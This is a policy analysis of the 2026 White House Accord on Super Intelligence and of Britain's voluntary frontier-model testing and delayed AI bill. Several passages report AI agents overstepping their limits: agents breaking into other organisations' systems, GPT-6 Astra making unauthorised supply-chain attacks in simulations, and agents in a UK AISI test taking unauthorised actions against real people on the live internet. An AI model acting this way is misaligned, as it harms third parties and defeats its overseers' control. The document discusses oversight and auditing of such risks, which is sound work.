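On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. All except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

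The Accord has four layers of control but originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
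| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January may not yet know which standards to audit against. The board committees' first reviews are due by the same day as the standards, so the committees may be able to confirm that a company has set up the right teams, but probably not that its controls work.

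The Accord also leaves the companies a lot of freedom. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas in Illinois the state will receive the audit reports, but only from 2028. Until then, the Accord could provide an outside audit at the six companies that signed it.

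Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. A company that openly missed a deadline would probably face only criticism, though one that falsely claimed in public to have met it might face legal action under general laws against misleading the public, which California is already using against OpenAI.

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). If the 120 days run from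 the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. The group could include whether the companies met the Accord's deadlines, but it isn't required to.

### Do promises lead to law or replace it?

One view is that voluntary commitments help prepare for law, because companies and officials learn what works before a legislature makes it compulsory. California's framework duty is the best example, and the 2026 review order could become another. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a compulsory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, and that the order creates one. The Accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

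The opposite view is that promises give legislators an excuse to do nothing. Events in Congress on the day of the signing seem to support this. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill to require developers to give a new federal board access to their models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

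The timing makes the Accord a weak explanation for either decision. Cruz objected before the White House released the text, and his stated reasons were that the bill would give the board too much power and would not deal with conflicting state laws. Johnson had already sent the House home early without taking up AI bills. He could cite the Accord as a reason not to legislate, but he had shown little interest in legislating before it existed. The Accord did not stop other legislators, since the sponsors of three federal safety bills published new texts or summaries in November and December.

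The evidence that voluntary commitments prepare the way for law is stronger, though it comes mainly from a state whose legislators already wanted a law. Companies' voluntary practice gave those legislators a text to work from, but it did not persuade Congress to pass a law. Legislators found it easier to require documents that companies were already publishing than to specify when a company must hold back a model. If Congress enacted the Accord as it stands, audits would become compulsory, but companies would still decide when to hold back a model.

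## Britain: government testing and a postponed AI bill

Britain has one of the world's best-funded government bodies for testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to submit their models to it. At a summit in November 2023, companies promised access to their models. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 its ministers had not introduced a bill to create them.

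### The Bletchley promises

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and nine companies backed a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

The statement was cautiously worded. Its backers "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together, and thought that models should be tested both before and after release. The UK government's summary of the summit described this as an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Sunak said the companies had granted Britain "privileged access", but UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the arrangement was binding, and it turned out to be voluntary. The same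 day, Labour, then in opposition, said it would make companies submit new models for independent safety tests before release.

Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, with priority access to a new supercomputer, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. A year later the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, usually called UK AISI. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its US counterpart receives, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

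### How access works

The developer decides whether UK AISI may test a model before release. The institute needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it assessed with CAISI in July 2026, but the strongest models are usually closed.

In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether compulsory testing would reduce the risk to the public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

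Parliament has had trouble finding out which companies cooperate. Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. He answered that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The institute publishes some evaluations of named models, but its main report of December 2025 combined the results for more than 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Combined results show how fast the technology is advancing without embarrassing any one developer, which may help keep developers cooperative. They are much less useful to a legislator who wants to know whether a particular company's safeguards work.

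Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that a July request to meet with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### What the testers learned in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). It found a significant improvement in the model's ability to carry out simulated cyberattacks that take many steps. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Because the institute runs the same tests on rival companies' models, it can compare their unreleased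 models, which no single developer can do.

In its tests, the institute gave Mythos explicit instructions and access to the systems it attacked, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The results therefore do not show how often the model would attack a well-defended company. Mythos also performed better with more computing power during testing, and thresholds based on training compute do not count that power.

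The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. On 28 September, after the release, it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on.

It is harder to establish what the developers changed as a result. Narayan, the minister responsible, has said that the institute works with companies to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a general claim that mentions no specific change to Mythos or Astra. The best-documented response to the Mythos findings came from the government, which wrote to British businesses urging their boards to make cybersecurity a priority.

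Government testers can also lose control of a model. On 28 July, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security. That security would become more important if a law gave the institute more dangerous models to test.

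### Access refused and restored

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it. This was the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told Byrne's committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. This restriction does not fully explain the refusal. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organisations.

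Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the official also said Washington wanted to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

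Britain had no legal way to respond, such as fining Anthropic for the refusal or delaying the model's release, so ministers negotiated. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

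### The bill that never arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) recalls. One of the planned bill's main purposes was to turn the voluntary testing agreements into a legal duty, according to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The dates then slipped:

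- **July 2024.** In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".
- **November 2024.** Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. A draft bill expected by the end of 2024 did not appear.
- **February 2025.** Unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration.
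- **March 2026.** Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, complained that a consultation expected the previous autumn had not appeared either (Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026)).
- **June 2026.** Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, did promise AI legislation, but for an "AI Growth Lab" in which companies could test products (Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*).

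Ministers' main public argument was that existing regulators should regulate the vast majority of AI systems where people use them. This argument holds for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it is a weak argument against a law on frontier AI, because the Hugging Face attack began before any customer had used the agents. According to Lord Holmes, the government had accepted that frontier AI needed new legislation.

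American policy is a plausible cause of the delay. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from JD Vance and Elon Musk was the reason the bill had not appeared. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign an international AI pledge in Paris. But the unnamed sources described a wish to please Washington, not an American request to drop the bill. The government also had domestic reasons to postpone new duties, since its AI plan of January 2025 had turned towards economic growth.

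Copyright probably made ministers more cautious too. In 2025 the two Houses of Parliament repeatedly sent a data bill back to each other while they argued over whether AI companies could train models on creative work without permission. To help settle the matter, Kyle set up a cross-party working group and promised a report within nine months (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)). An AI bill would have given peers another chance to add copyright rules, even if ministers had limited it to safety tests. Ministers may have wanted to wait for this reason, though they did not say so publicly.

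### September to December 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and the technology department that was responsible for the bill no longer exists. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban, drafted it. The bill defines superintelligent AI by whether a system could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading human authorities, rather than by a compute threshold, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Better training methods would not make this definition outdated, but developers might not know that a system met it until they had built the system. The government declined to back the ban but left open narrower action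 on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Bills without government support rarely become law in Britain.

On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, of which Sobel had been a member, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but some of them had told the committee that they needed money more than powers. The committee's proposal was also much broader than the manifesto's promise to regulate only a handful of developers, because a law on human rights would affect employers, police forces and public services. A broad bill would deal with more kinds of harm but would probably attract more opponents and take longer to pass. The government missed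 the deadline to reply and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Ministers instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. On 12 October Narayan announced amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, replied that there was "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that AI agents attack. Those operators may not know that an AI agent was involved, and they cannot report an agent's escape if the agent never reached them. Lord Tarassenko proposed separate amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI (Mondaq's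 *Digital Explainer*).

By 30 November Burnham's tone was much more urgent. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point", and quoted UK AISI's view that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among the G20 large economies on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027. In the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough.

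### What companies told Parliament

The Joint Committee questioned Meta and Microsoft on 25 February 2026 about whether existing safeguards were adequate (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*), and it had already heard from Google. This public evidence does not show whether the three companies wanted Britain to make testing compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory incident reporting in Australia, but that does not show whether they wanted compulsory testing in Britain, because a company can support reporting and still want to decide who tests its unreleased models.

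Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said in City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* that AI companies were lobbying governments to stall regulation by claiming it would crush innovation. He did not name a company or describe any request to British ministers. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that found a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of the promised bill, because testing a few frontier models before release would not normally delay the whole economy's use of AI by five years. There is therefore too little evidence to credit or blame any developer for the bill's absence.

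### Would a law have given Britain more?

Supporters of cooperation can point to what UK AISI has learned. In August 2026 Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). The EU has a binding law, yet its cybersecurity agency did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

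A British statute might not have prevented the September refusals either. A statute that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations could use. It could have covered the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. But the companies would then have had to choose between obeying British law and following a White House request, and they might have released the models in Britain later or not at all.

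The opposing view is that access that a company or a foreign government can withdraw is not oversight. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He may prove too pessimistic, since Britain regained access within weeks. But UK AISI's findings do not oblige a developer to fix anything or postpone a release, and they did not when every company was cooperating.

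Cooperation has probably given Britain more technical knowledge than an early statute would have, because the institute was testing unreleased models within months of the summit. But it has not given ministers control over what companies do with the results. A modest law could improve on this without ending the cooperation. It could require developers to notify the government of each new frontier model, and ministers to publish any refusal to allow testing. With those rules in place, Parliament would not have had to learn about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times.
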